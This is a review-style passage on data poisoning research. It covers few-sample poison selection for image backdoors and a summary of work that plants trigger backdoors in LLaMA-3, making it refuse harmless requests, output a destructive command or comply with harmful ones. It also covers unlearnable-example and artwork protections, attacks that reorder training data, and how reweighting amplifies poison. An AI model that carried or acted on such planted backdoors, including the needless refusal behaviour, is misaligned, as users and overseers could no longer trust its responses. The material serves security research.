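*Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that use wrong labels and poison very few images, such as 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Its method, DFCS, chooses images without considering how hard they are to classify. It divides the images outside the target class into groups of similar images, one group for each image to be poisoned, and takes the most typical image from each group. Across three data sets and two triggers, DFCS had an average attack success rate of 96.3 percent. The paper's results for other methods average 88 percent for selection by forgetting counts and 83 percent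 for random choice. DFCS had the highest average in all six settings, ahead of the best competitor by 2.4 to 8.7 percentage points.

Comparisons on CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger help explain this. Random images with the same mix of classes did 11 points worse than DFCS, so the mix wasn't the main reason. Taking a random image from each group instead of the most typical one did 7 points worse. Another version selected images so as to keep every image as close as possible to a selected one, which can mean selecting some from sparse regions of the data. Its success rate was about 51 percent, compared with 98 percent for DFCS.

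This is compatible with the clean-label results, in which unusual images worked best. A wrong label already makes nearly any image hard to classify, as in the last row of the single-score table, so the attacker gains less by choosing harder images. Showing the trigger with many kinds of content may matter more. Yang and colleagues leave clean-label attacks to future work, so it is not known whether varied content would also matter more than difficulty when the labels are correct.

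In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences between sets of poisoned examples in language models. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model on clean data plus a few poisoned examples, each pairing a prompt that contains a trigger with the response the attacker wants. The three planted behaviours were refusing harmless requests, answering with a destructive computer command, and agreeing to harmful requests. Each comparison kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and the attack success rate ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending only on which poisoned examples were used.

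In one experiment, the attacker added four examples to 200 clean ones to make the model refuse harmless requests. The success rate was 76 percent when the attacker chose the four for their combined effect, 49 percent with the four that worked best individually, and 0 percent with four copies of the single best example. For the jointly chosen set, the success rate rose sharply from 0 percent with two examples to 33 percent with three and 76 percent with four.

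Muhamed and colleagues describe the problem by writing the success of a set S as

success(S) = c + (sum of aᵢ over the examples in S) + (sum of bᵢⱼ over the pairs in S) + …

Here aᵢ is the effect of example i by itself, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having i and j together. bᵢⱼ is negative when the two examples are redundant and positive when they complement each other. Ranking examples one by one uses only the aᵢ, and estimating those more accurately can't make up for the missing bᵢⱼ.

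A linear model with one weight per word shows how copies of one poisoned prompt can fail where different prompts succeed. Suppose that every prompt has a refusal score of −4 before the model trains on the poison, and that training must raise the score of each poisoned prompt to 4. Each poisoned prompt contains the trigger and three words that no other prompt contains. If the poison is four copies of one prompt, the prompt's four words share the increase of 8 equally, so the trigger gets a weight of 2. A new prompt with the trigger then has a score of −2, so the model answers it normally.

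Each of the four different prompts moves the trigger's weight, along with the weights of only its own three other words. The trigger's weight therefore grows four times as fast as the others and ends at about 4.6. A new prompt with the trigger then has a score of 0.6, and the model refuses it. With only two different prompts, the trigger's weight would be 3.2, which is too low for the model to refuse the new prompt. Training on copies of one prompt can reduce the loss on that prompt to almost nothing without teaching the model a rule that applies to other prompts.

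The effective sets found by Muhamed and colleagues are consistent with this account. The four prompts in the 76 percent set covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. But variety alone doesn't explain how well a set works. Ranking examples by TRAK, an estimate of influence, while penalizing similar examples reached 76 percent on a larger version of the refusal task, close to the 80 percent reached by choosing sets as a whole. On the command task, it reached only 49 percent, while choosing sets as a whole reached 69 percent.

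The results are also a reason not to rely on influence scores for single examples. On the task of agreeing to harmful requests, sets chosen using three of five such scores had an attack success rate of 0 percent, while random sets averaged 28 percent. In a smaller language model, TRAK chose higher-scoring examples when the number of candidates increased from 900 to 50,000, but the attack success rate fell from 36 to 16 percent.

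### Testing defences against selected poison

Researchers usually test defences on poisoned examples picked at random. Results from Muhamed and colleagues suggest that this can make an attack seem much weaker than it could be. The table gives success rates for the three behaviours, with two to five poisoned examples among 100 or 200 clean ones. For each of the last two columns, the attacker could make 1,500 trial runs of fine-tuning.

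| Planted behaviour | Average random set | Best random set | Set chosen as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Answering with a destructive command | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 28% | 52% | 67% |

On the refusal task, 82 percent of random sets failed every time, even without a defence. Someone who tested a defence on one of these sets would see the attack fail and might credit the defence. Muhamed and colleagues argue that a claim about vulnerability should therefore state how much effort the attacker put into choosing the poison. They estimate that a search costs roughly $75 to $150 in computing, which a motivated attacker could afford.

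The chosen sets also partly worked on models the attacker hadn't optimized them for. Muhamed and colleagues tried them on nine other models, comparing the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random ones. The chosen sets did better on six of the nine models for refusals and for harmful requests, but on only four for the command.

Choosing which images to poison by forgetting count, rather than at random, can make an attack more successful on an undefended model but less successful against some defences. Wu and colleagues tested seven defences against clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. With a patch trigger, selection raised the success rate from 19 to 53 percent before any defence, and the selected attack remained more successful after six of the seven. For example, removing neurons that clean data rarely activate lowered the success rate to 14 percent for the random attack and 31 percent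 for the selected one. With a blended trigger, selection raised the success rate from 58 to 76 percent before any defence, but the selected attack was less successful than the random one after three of the seven. One of these three defences lowered the selected attack's success rate to zero and the random attack's to 27 percent.

Muhamed and colleagues didn't test their sets against active defences, such as filters for suspicious examples, or adapt the attacker's search to a particular defence. They leave both to future work. They did test doubling the clean data while keeping the same poisoned examples. This reduced the attack's success rate to zero when every training step used all the data. With ordinary minibatches, the success rate still reached 71 percent in individual runs, so a defence that seems to work completely in one training run may fail in another.

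## Protecting data by lowering or raising its loss

Owners who want people to see their images but not train models on them can add faint noise before publishing. They hope a model trained on the noisy images will do badly on ordinary ones. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), the noise succeeds against an image generator if the generator produces poor pictures or fails to imitate a style.

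Noise that lowers the loss on the protected images and noise that raises it can both reduce a classifier's accuracy on new images from about 95 percent to below 20 percent.

### Leaving nothing to fit

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) argued that examples with higher loss contribute more to learning, and that an example with almost no loss leaves training nothing to correct. They therefore proposed that owners protect their data by adding noise that makes its loss small. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people generally can't see.

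To calculate the noise, they start with an untrained surrogate network. They train it for a few steps on the noisy images, adjust the noise to lower the surrogate's loss, and repeat until the surrogate classifies nearly all the images correctly. In symbols, they look for

min over w of min over noise of [average loss at w on the images plus noise]

Both steps here lower the same loss, whereas in most poisoning problems the attacker raises a loss that the learner lowers. The surrogate trains only briefly between adjustments to the noise. If it first learned to classify the images by their content, the loss would already be low and the noise could lower it only a little further.

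The noise can be a separate pattern for every image or one pattern for each class. On CIFAR-10, separate patterns reduced a ResNet-18 network's test accuracy from 94.77 to 19.93 percent, and class patterns reduced it to 16.42 percent. Separate patterns calculated on ResNet-18 also reduced the test accuracy of three other networks to between 19 and 29 percent.

### Raising the loss instead

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) raised the loss instead. They trained a network on clean images, froze it, and changed each image, but not its label, to make the network's loss as high as possible. Turner and colleagues had used similar changes to strengthen a backdoor, but this method has no trigger, and the owner alters every image.

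Fowl and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and the same limit on pixel changes:

| Training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% |
| With random noise | 90.52% |
| With loss-minimizing noise | 19.85% |
| With loss-maximizing noise | 6.25% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent, so the network trained on loss-maximizing noise must have learned something that made it choose wrong answers.

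Huang and colleagues had also tested loss-maximizing noise, and found that a separate noise pattern for each image didn't stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues used 250 optimization steps instead of 20, and allowed for random cropping and flipping when they calculated the noise. These differences may explain the conflicting results.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, the way the noise raised the loss made a large difference to accuracy. Accuracy was 66.56 percent with clean images and 36.63 percent when the noise simply raised the loss. It fell to 1.45 percent when the noise pushed all images of a class towards one chosen wrong class.

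### Why both directions work

The two methods measure loss under different models. Loss-minimizing noise gives a low loss under a surrogate that has trained on the noise, while loss-maximizing noise gives a high loss under a network trained on clean images. The model that eventually trains on the protected images starts from random parameters and gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 10 percent. Its initial loss is therefore about 2.3 on any image, which leaves plenty of loss to reduce with either kind of noise.

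Training also succeeds in reducing the loss on images with loss-maximizing noise. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on such images, and it classified 99.99 percent of them correctly. It classified only 6.16 percent correctly after they removed the noise.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) that the network learns the noise instead of the content. They separated the noise from the images, labelled each noise pattern with its image's class, and fitted a linear classifier to the patterns. It correctly classified all the loss-minimizing patterns and 91.5 percent of the loss-maximizing ones. The latter figure rose to 100 percent when the noise pushed each class towards a chosen wrong class. A linear classifier got only 49.9 percent of the clean images right.

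Faint noise can be easy to learn because its small changes add up over many pixels. Suppose noise shifts each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 8, in a pattern shared by the whole class. A linear model can multiply each number by +1 or −1 to match the direction of its shift and add up the results, so the noise contributes 8 × 3,072 = 24,576. If the picture's own values varied independently by about 60, they would mostly cancel and contribute only about 60 × √3,072, or 3,300.

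Once the network relies on the noise, its error is small and it has little reason to learn the content.

To test the explanation, Yu and colleagues generated random patterns that were easy to tell apart by class, without using any images or measuring any loss. The patterns reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.54 percent. They took less than three seconds to make, while loss-minimizing noise took about an hour. The patterns had to be made of blocks of identical pixels, because otherwise networks trained with random cropping and flipping still became accurate.

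Loss-maximizing noise also adds features of other classes to the images. If the noise makes the frozen network classify a dog as a cat, the new network learns to associate those cat features with the label "dog", and later classifies real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues confirmed that networks confused the pairs of classes that the noise had linked. When they relabelled the protected images with the classes that the frozen network predicted for them, test accuracy rose from 6.25 to 75.69 percent.

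### What the network still learns

A network that relies on noise may have learned about the content too. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested this by keeping all but the last layer of networks trained on protected images and training a new last layer on 5,000 clean ones. They did this for checkpoints saved throughout training and reported the best result:

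| Images used to train the earlier layers | Test accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 35.97% |
| Loss-minimizing noise, one pattern per class | 34.09% |
| Loss-minimizing noise, one pattern per image | 39.56% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Loss-maximizing noise | 69.99% |

With loss-maximizing noise, the original network's test accuracy was about 8 percent, but its earlier layers had learned features good enough for 70 percent accuracy. These features kept improving throughout training. With random class patterns, useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data, perhaps because the network hadn't yet learned to rely on the patterns and its errors were still large. Those features later deteriorated.

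The argument that no loss means no learning therefore needs two corrections. The new model does have a loss at the start, and reduces it by learning the noise. Also, although loss-minimizing noise leaves the network with few useful features, other kinds of noise can leave it with many, even if its test accuracy is just as low. A narrower version of the argument still holds: once a shortcut has removed most of the error, the content has little further effect on the parameters. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with the finding that networks trained from scratch on effectively protected images changed their parameters much less than networks trained on clean ones.

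Low test accuracy may not satisfy an owner who cares about privacy. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) proposes that a model trained on protected data should perform as if it had never seen the data. By this standard, 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level, is better protection than 6 percent, because a model that scores below chance has learned something about the classes.

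Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found an exception to the linear version of the shortcut explanation. Autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's value depends on its neighbours, reduced test accuracy to 13.77 percent, although a linear classifier fitted only 39.58 percent of the patterns. A small convolutional network can distinguish these patterns, so the noise may need to be simple but not necessarily linear.

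### Mixing protected and clean images

Most owners control only a small part of a training set. Huang and colleagues protected different shares of CIFAR-10 with separate patterns for each image, and compared training on everything with training on the clean images alone:

| Share protected | All images | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
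| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | — |

The model was still fairly accurate when 80 percent of the images were protected. The protected images added little, but they didn't stop the model from learning from the clean ones. This is probably because a network that relies on the noise predicts the clean images badly, so those images have the largest gradients and push the network to learn their content.

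Protection works better when it covers everything the model could learn about a class. When Huang and colleagues used class patterns to protect only the birds, the model misclassified almost all new birds but did well on the other classes. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports nearly zero accuracy on protected classes for both this older noise and its own method, FUSE.

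Huang and colleagues also protected the photographs of 50 people in a set of more than 10,000. The trained model recognized new pictures of them 16 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for everyone else. It could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from everybody else's pictures. Fowl and colleagues reduced the recognition rate for protected people to 8 percent with loss-maximizing noise.

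Some newer noise makes a model less accurate than it would be without the protected images. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on a clean half of the data was 91.16 percent accurate, and adding protected images lowered its accuracy to 69.68 percent. A developer who noticed the drop would have a reason to leave the protected images out.

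### Adversarial training and pretrained models

Adversarial training weakens most of these methods. At every step, the developer changes the images slightly to raise the model's loss, then trains on the changed images. These changes can be as large as the protective noise, so the model can't rely on that noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) points out that the changes also restore the loss that the noise was meant to remove.

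Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that adversarial training reached 85.64 percent accuracy on images with loss-minimizing noise and 85.32 percent on images with loss-maximizing noise, close to the 87.16 percent it reached on clean images. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* proposed noise that minimizes the loss during adversarial training itself, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues still reached 87.07 percent against this noise with different training settings.

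Adversarial training takes much more computation and lowers accuracy even when the training images are clean. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13 to 47.91 percent on ImageNet. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a method for class patterns that needs less computation. They fit a linear classifier to the protected images and remove from each image the directions the classifier uses, which mostly contain the noise. This raised accuracy on loss-minimizing class patterns from 14.49 to 89.98 percent, but on loss-maximizing noise only from 7.96 to 14.74 percent.

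Pretraining may be a greater problem for data owners, because many developers start from a pretrained model anyway. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on protected CIFAR-10 images. The table also includes GUE (a 2024 scheme) and BAIT (their own method). Lower accuracy means better protection.

| Protection | Trained from scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, images compressed as JPEG |
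|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-minimizing noise | 16.42% | 61.82% | 69.91% |
| *Robust Unlearnable Examples* | 15.18% | 74.46% | 78.34% |
| Random patterns of Yu and colleagues | 13.54% | 54.20% | 63.48% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% | 68.39% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 17.12% |

The pretrained network reached 84.10 percent accuracy on clean images, or 80.03 percent after compression at the same medium quality setting. It already had features that described the content, so using the noise was no longer the easiest way to reduce the loss. Its parameters changed about as much when it trained on images with loss-minimizing noise as on clean images. Calculating that noise on a pretrained surrogate lowered accuracy only from 61.82 to 59.84 percent.

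BAIT calculates noise strong enough to override an image's content. For example, it adds the "cat" pattern to a picture of a dog and adjusts the pattern until a pretrained surrogate model classifies the picture as a cat. The owner then publishes cat pictures with the cat pattern and dog pictures with the dog pattern. BAIT resisted all but extreme JPEG compression, which raised accuracy to 68.08 percent but visibly damaged the images. The linear removal method may defeat BAIT because it uses one pattern per class.

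Other recent methods also reportedly outperform earlier ones. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) found that existing methods had limited resistance to five defences, and that its own method, DUNE, outperformed 12 others, including against defences adapted to DUNE. FUSE was designed partly for training sets that mix protected and clean images, which make older methods less effective.

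### Artwork and image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to predict the noise that has been added to a picture. The loss measures the error in that prediction. Someone imitating an artist typically fine-tunes such a model on a few of the artist's works. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) protects paintings by changing them to raise this training loss, so that the model treats them as unlike real images and can't imitate them well. *Mist* (2023) combines two kinds of protective noise to work against several methods of imitation. *Glaze* (2023) instead changes how a model represents an artwork's style. Imitators can still use an artist's older, unprotected works.

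*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) instead aims to damage an image generator for everyone who uses it. The attacker chooses a concept, such as "dog", and an unrelated one, such as "cat". The attacker then slightly changes real photographs of dogs so that an image generator represents them much like cats, and publishes them with captions about dogs. To a person, the photographs still look like correctly captioned dogs, but a model that trains on them learns to draw cats when asked for dogs.

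Shan and colleagues tested a model trained from scratch on a million images and three pretrained models updated with 100,000 more. About 50 Nightshade images made 70 to 80 percent of the generated pictures wrong, and 200 made more than 84 percent wrong. Simply captioning cats as dogs took 750 images to make 85 percent wrong on the pretrained models. Glaze, designed for a different purpose, needed about 800 images to succeed as a poison.

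Shan and colleagues give two reasons why so few images are enough. First, even a huge data set contains few images of most concepts. In a collection of 600 million images, more than 92 percent of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04 percent of the captions. Second, ordinary pictures of dogs vary so much that their gradients partly cancel, while Nightshade images all push the model towards the same typical cat.

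Cancellation can't be the whole explanation. If the clean gradients were completely unrelated, the number of poisoned images needed would grow with the square root of the number of clean ones. Shan and colleagues found that it grew in direct proportion, staying at about 2 percent of the clean images related to the concept. At that rate, a concept with 240,000 related images would need about 4,800 poisoned ones, so the figure of 50 to 200 may not apply to a large model trained from scratch.

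Nightshade images are hard to filter out, even though they are meant to have a high loss. Shan and colleagues used a clean pretrained model to find the images with the highest loss. This caught 47 percent of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones, many of which were also hard to predict. Removing the flagged images lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5 percentage points, because 159 of the 300 poisoned images remained.

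### Removing the protection

Once someone has copied a protected image, its owner can't update the protection, so a single alteration has to work against every future model. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools for altering photographs of faces. They showed that a developer doesn't need to know how the tools work, and can keep the pictures until a better recognition model overcomes the protection.

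Artists face the same problem. People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times by June 2025, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025). But an imitator can often weaken the protection by adding noise to an image and then using a diffusion model to produce a clean, enlarged copy. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested this on cartoons by one artist and found that Glaze 2.0, an update meant to be more robust, protected them no better than the earlier version.

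Anyone can also use the protection tools to make examples for training a detector. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LightShed*, and their detector identified 99.98 percent of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. LightShed also estimates the protective noise and subtracts it from the image. Shan and colleagues had argued that artists would benefit even if developers learned to detect Nightshade, because developers would leave their images out of training. Artists lose that benefit if developers can remove the noise and train on the images.

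Newer removal tools work against several kinds of protection. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that its tool, EditorClean, made protected images usable again for fine-tuning a model on a particular subject and for imitating an artist's style.

The remaining protection differs from one artwork to another. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) measures it for each work after either JPEG compression or the stronger treatment with added noise and enlargement, then uses these measurements to predict which method and strength will suit a new work. According to the paper, many protections aim to make imitation take more effort, which is a more modest goal than making an image impossible to learn from.

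## Training rules that give hard examples extra weight, or cap it

When all examples have equal weight, a badly predicted example changes the model more only because its gradient is larger. Many training methods increase this effect by giving such examples more weight or selecting them more often. Others limit how much any single example can change the model. These choices affect how much an attacker, or a group of users acting together, can achieve with a given share of the data.

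### Boosting and wrong labels

Boosting combines many weak classifiers, such as rules that each check for one word in an email, into an accurate weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, weights each training example by e^(−hy), where h is the current score of the vote and y is the label. Misclassified examples therefore count more when the algorithm chooses the next weak classifier. If every score is either 4 or −4, a mislabelled email has about 3,000 times the weight of a correctly labelled one. Under logistic loss, it would have only about 55 times the weight.

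Researchers had noticed by 2000 that AdaBoost often did badly on data with wrong labels, and developed versions with gentler weights. LogitBoost uses logistic loss, and MadaBoost caps each example's weight. Long and Servedio proved in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2008) that such changes can't solve the problem in general. Their theorem covers smooth convex losses that fall towards zero as the score for the correct label rises. For any such loss and any rate of random label flips below 50 percent, there is a tiny data set that boosting learns perfectly from clean labels, but on which it gets half the examples wrong when trained with flipped labels. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total voting weight prevents this.

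The journal version of Long and Servedio (2009) uses four examples with two inputs each, all labelled +1. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. A model that uses only the first input classifies all four correctly.

Suppose γ is 0.01, the loss is logistic and 10 percent of the labels are flipped. The flipped copies of (1, 0) stop the first weight from growing beyond about 2.3, where the gradient from each flipped copy is about ten times as large as that from each correct one, so one flipped copy in ten roughly cancels out the other nine. A weight of 2.3 gives the other points scores of only 0.02, because their first input is so small. The model can lower its loss on them further by using the second input, which is largest for the point at (0.01, 0.05). The second weight therefore rises to about 18.8,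 which gives the two points at (0.01, −0.01) a score of −0.16 and misclassifies them. Any linear classifier that minimizes logistic loss would make the same mistake, with or without boosting.

Long and Servedio also generated 100 larger data sets with about 10 percent of the labels flipped. A simple majority vote over 21 features would have been wrong only on the flipped labels. AdaBoost had an average training error of 33 percent, LogitBoost 30 percent and MadaBoost 27 percent. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examined the weights that LogitBoost gave to similar data. Many mislabelled examples had weights close to the maximum, while the types of correctly labelled examples that the model tends to misclassify had small weights.

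Mansour, Nock and Williamson attribute the failure to linear models, not to the loss or the boosting algorithm (*Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, 2023). In the four-point example, a model that could set each point's score separately would give all four a 90 percent probability of +1 and classify them correctly.

Giving every example equal weight can also cause errors. The unhinged loss, 1 − hy, has the same slope at every score, so random label flips shrink the average gradient without changing its direction. A model trained with it classifies the four points correctly despite the flipped labels. But in *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) constructed another small data set on which such a model gets half the data wrong even when every label is correct. They explain that raising the score on an example the model already gets right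 lowers the loss as much as the same improvement on a mistake. On natural data, models trained with this loss have had reasonable accuracy.

Another option is a non-convex loss, which can flatten out for confident mistakes. The boosting algorithm BrownBoost uses such a loss, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support the claim that BrownBoost tolerates wrong labels.

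### Selecting examples by loss

Some methods speed up the training of neural networks by skipping examples that the model already predicts well. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested two of them. One, Selective Backprop, calculates the loss on every example but the gradient, which takes more computation, only on the examples it selects. In its stricter version, an example's chance of selection is the square of the share of recent losses that are lower than its own. An example with a higher loss than 95 percent of recent examples has a 90 percent chance, and one with a higher loss than 20 percent has a 4 percent chance. The model therefore trains on the harder example more than 20 times as often, and the harder example usually has a larger gradient too.

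The other method samples examples in proportion to their loss, but only when it estimates that this will speed up training.

Hu and colleagues corrupted a quarter or half of the CIFAR-10 training images, for instance by giving them random labels or replacing the pictures with noise. The table shows the test error:

| Training method | Clean data | 25% random labels | 50% random labels | 50% noise images |
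|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.28% | 8.53% | 13.27% | 6.72% |
| Selective Backprop, using half the examples | 4.26% | 9.03% | 14.66% | 8.47% |
| Selective Backprop, using a third | 4.39% | 12.28% | 33.73% | 17.92% |
| Sampling in proportion to loss, using as few as a third | 4.81% | 8.65% | 13.20% | 6.89% |

On clean data, the stricter Selective Backprop needed only a third of the gradient calculations to approach the error of ordinary training. With half the labels random, its accuracy was 66 percent, compared with 87 percent for ordinary training. The milder version did much less harm and still halved the work with 25 percent random labels. Sampling in proportion to loss did about as well as ordinary training on most of the corrupted data, but it saved almost no work, probably because it was rarely active.

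Corrupted examples were overrepresented among those selected, so Hu and colleagues tried selecting examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its loss. This worked much better with random labels but slightly worse with noise images. A likely reason is that the model can still be certain about a clear picture of a dog that has the wrong label, but is uncertain about pure noise whatever its label.

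These corruptions were random. Poisoned examples with similar gradients could benefit more from such a rule.

### Changing only the order of the data

An attacker who controls the software that loads the data can change the order of training without altering any example. If training uses every example once per pass, they all still have equal weight, but the order matters because each gradient depends on the parameters left by the previous steps. The resulting difference in the parameters grows with the square of the learning rate.

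In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate model alongside the victim's model and sorted the data by the surrogate's loss. They tried four orders: rising, falling, alternating between the extremes and moving inwards, and starting in the middle and moving outwards. A ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 reached 90.5 percent accuracy. Sorting whole minibatches lowered this to 78–80 percent. Models attacked by sorting individual examples into new minibatches reached 26–31 percent in the first pass, before the reordering began, and did little better than chance afterwards.

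Sorting individual examples by loss can be very damaging, as the spam filter with ten mislabelled emails among 1,000 shows. Suppose each minibatch has 100 emails and every score has a size of 4. A random minibatch contains about one mislabelled email, with a pull of 0.98 against 1.8 for the other 99. Sorting by loss puts all ten in the same minibatch, with a total pull of 9.8 against 1.6 for the other 90. The filter then moves mostly towards the wrong labels on that step, even though no email has been used twice.

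When the developer drew the data afresh for each pass, sorting whole minibatches had almost no effect on accuracy, which stayed at about 89–90 percent. The earlier drop therefore probably came from repeating the same minibatches, not from the order of their losses. Sorting individual examples still did severe damage with data drawn afresh, and the order that starts in the middle gave an accuracy of 35 percent.

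Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images. They searched for sets of images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned minibatch, and trained the model on those instead. A flag-like trigger had an attack success rate of 91 percent when the attacker had access to the model and 56 percent when they had only a surrogate. A trigger of white lines, which altered the images by the same amount, had rates of 34 and 18 percent.

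### Rare groups, poison and coordinated users

Developers also give errors extra weight to make models fairer. A model can have good average accuracy but do badly on a small group, and the developer often doesn't know which examples belong to that group. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, uses errors as a stand-in for group labels. It trains a deliberately limited first model, then trains a second model on the same data, counting each of the first model's mistakes several times.

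In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Just Train Twice, which gives hard examples extra weight, on photographs of land birds and water birds. Water birds on land were the rarest group. When 1 percent of the data carried a backdoor with wrong labels, the method gave extra weight to 95 percent of the rarest group and 5 percent of the common groups, but also to 98.5 percent of the poisoned images. With a clean-label attack, it gave extra weight to every poisoned image. In one experiment, the extra weight raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 97 percent. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, difficulty measures based on loss can't distinguish poison from a legitimate minority.

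The same rule can help people who want to influence a model through their own data. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of job applicants who all insert the same formatting tag into their résumés so that a screening system links the tag to a sought-after skill. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. Technically it resembles a backdoor, and researchers measure its success as the share of ordinary inputs that get the chosen label once someone adds the signal, which in this example is the tag.

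Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the formal framework in 2023, proved a lower bound on success for a near-optimal classifier:

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − s)/s) · Δ · ξ − a term for the classifier's imperfection

Here, s is the group's share of the data, and ξ is an upper bound on the share of clean data that already carries the signal. Δ measures how strongly the clean data favour another label for inputs with the signal.

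Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, point out that s is the wrong number to use if the developer reweights the data. They replace it with an effective share, which for Just Train Twice is

effective share = s · (λ · g + 1 − g) / (λ · e + 1 − e)

λ is the extra weight given to errors, g is the first model's error rate on the group's examples, and e is its error rate on all the data. The numerator's bracket is the average weight of a group member's example, and the denominator is the average weight of all examples. The group gains whenever g is larger than e.

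Suppose a group supplies 2 percent of the data, and examples the first model gets wrong have a weight of 20 while the rest have a weight of 1. If the first model gets 10 percent of all examples wrong, but 90 percent of the group's, the average weight is 18.1 for the group and 2.9 overall. The group's effective share of the data is then 0.02 × 18.1/2.9, or about 12.5 percent. If the first model got all the group's examples wrong and no others, the share would be 29 percent.

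If Δ is 1 and ξ is 1 percent, the bound guarantees a success rate of 51 percent with a 2 percent share and 93 percent with a 12.5 percent share, for an otherwise perfect classifier. Reweighting also changes the clean data, so the bound for reweighted data includes a correction, which these figures assume is zero.

For a large group, the effect can reverse. A group with 30 percent of the data may be common enough for the first model to learn its signal. If that model gets only 5 percent of the group's examples wrong, and 10 percent of all examples as before, the group's average weight is 1.95. Its effective share then falls from 30 percent to about 20 percent (0.30 × 1.95/2.9).

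Ben-Dov and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with Just Train Twice and a similar method, Learning from Failure. On CIFAR-10, the group gave its images a chosen label and added 2 to the value of every second pixel in every second row, a change people can't see. Small groups had more success than under ordinary training, but the advantage began to reverse when the group supplied about 10 percent of the training data, or about 20 percent in a test on artificial data with two inputs. The researchers conclude that a large group should adapt its strategy to the training rule.

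They also studied CVaR-DRO, a method that repeatedly shifts weight towards the examples the current model predicts worst. On the bird photographs, when the group supplied 30 percent of the training data, its success swung between almost none and almost complete from one pass over the data to the next, so the outcome depended on when training stopped. Developers usually stop when accuracy is highest on a separate validation set. If that set contained none of the group's examples, this eliminated the group's success. If the group could also contribute to the validation set, its share there mattered much more than its share of the training data, whereas under ordinary training the share of the training data mattered much more.

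Members can also choose their signal to suit the training method. Gradient descent tends to learn simple features and overlook complex ones, so the clean data interferes less with a signal placed in an overlooked feature.

### Capping each example's gradient

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C and keeps its direction:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of the gradient)

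To limit the influence of individual examples, the developer has to clip each example's gradient before averaging. Clipping only a minibatch's average gradient shortens the step but doesn't change the relative influence of the examples in it.

Assume that every email in the spam filter example with ten mislabelled emails has a sensitivity of length 1. Without clipping, the mislabelled emails have 36 percent of the total pull. Clipping at a threshold of 0.1 reduces the pull of each mislabelled email from 0.98 to 0.1 and leaves the pull of each correctly labelled email at 0.018, so the mislabelled share falls to 5 percent. With a threshold below 0.018, every email has the same pull, as under the unhinged loss.

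Clipping also limits the influence of high-leverage points. In the earlier regression example, three points at (1, 1) and one at (10, 0) gave a line through the origin with a slope of 0.03. If each point's gradient is clipped to a maximum length of 1, the slope settles at 0.67, where the far point's clipped gradient balances the combined gradients of the other three. Trimmed-loss training, by contrast, could discard one of the good points.

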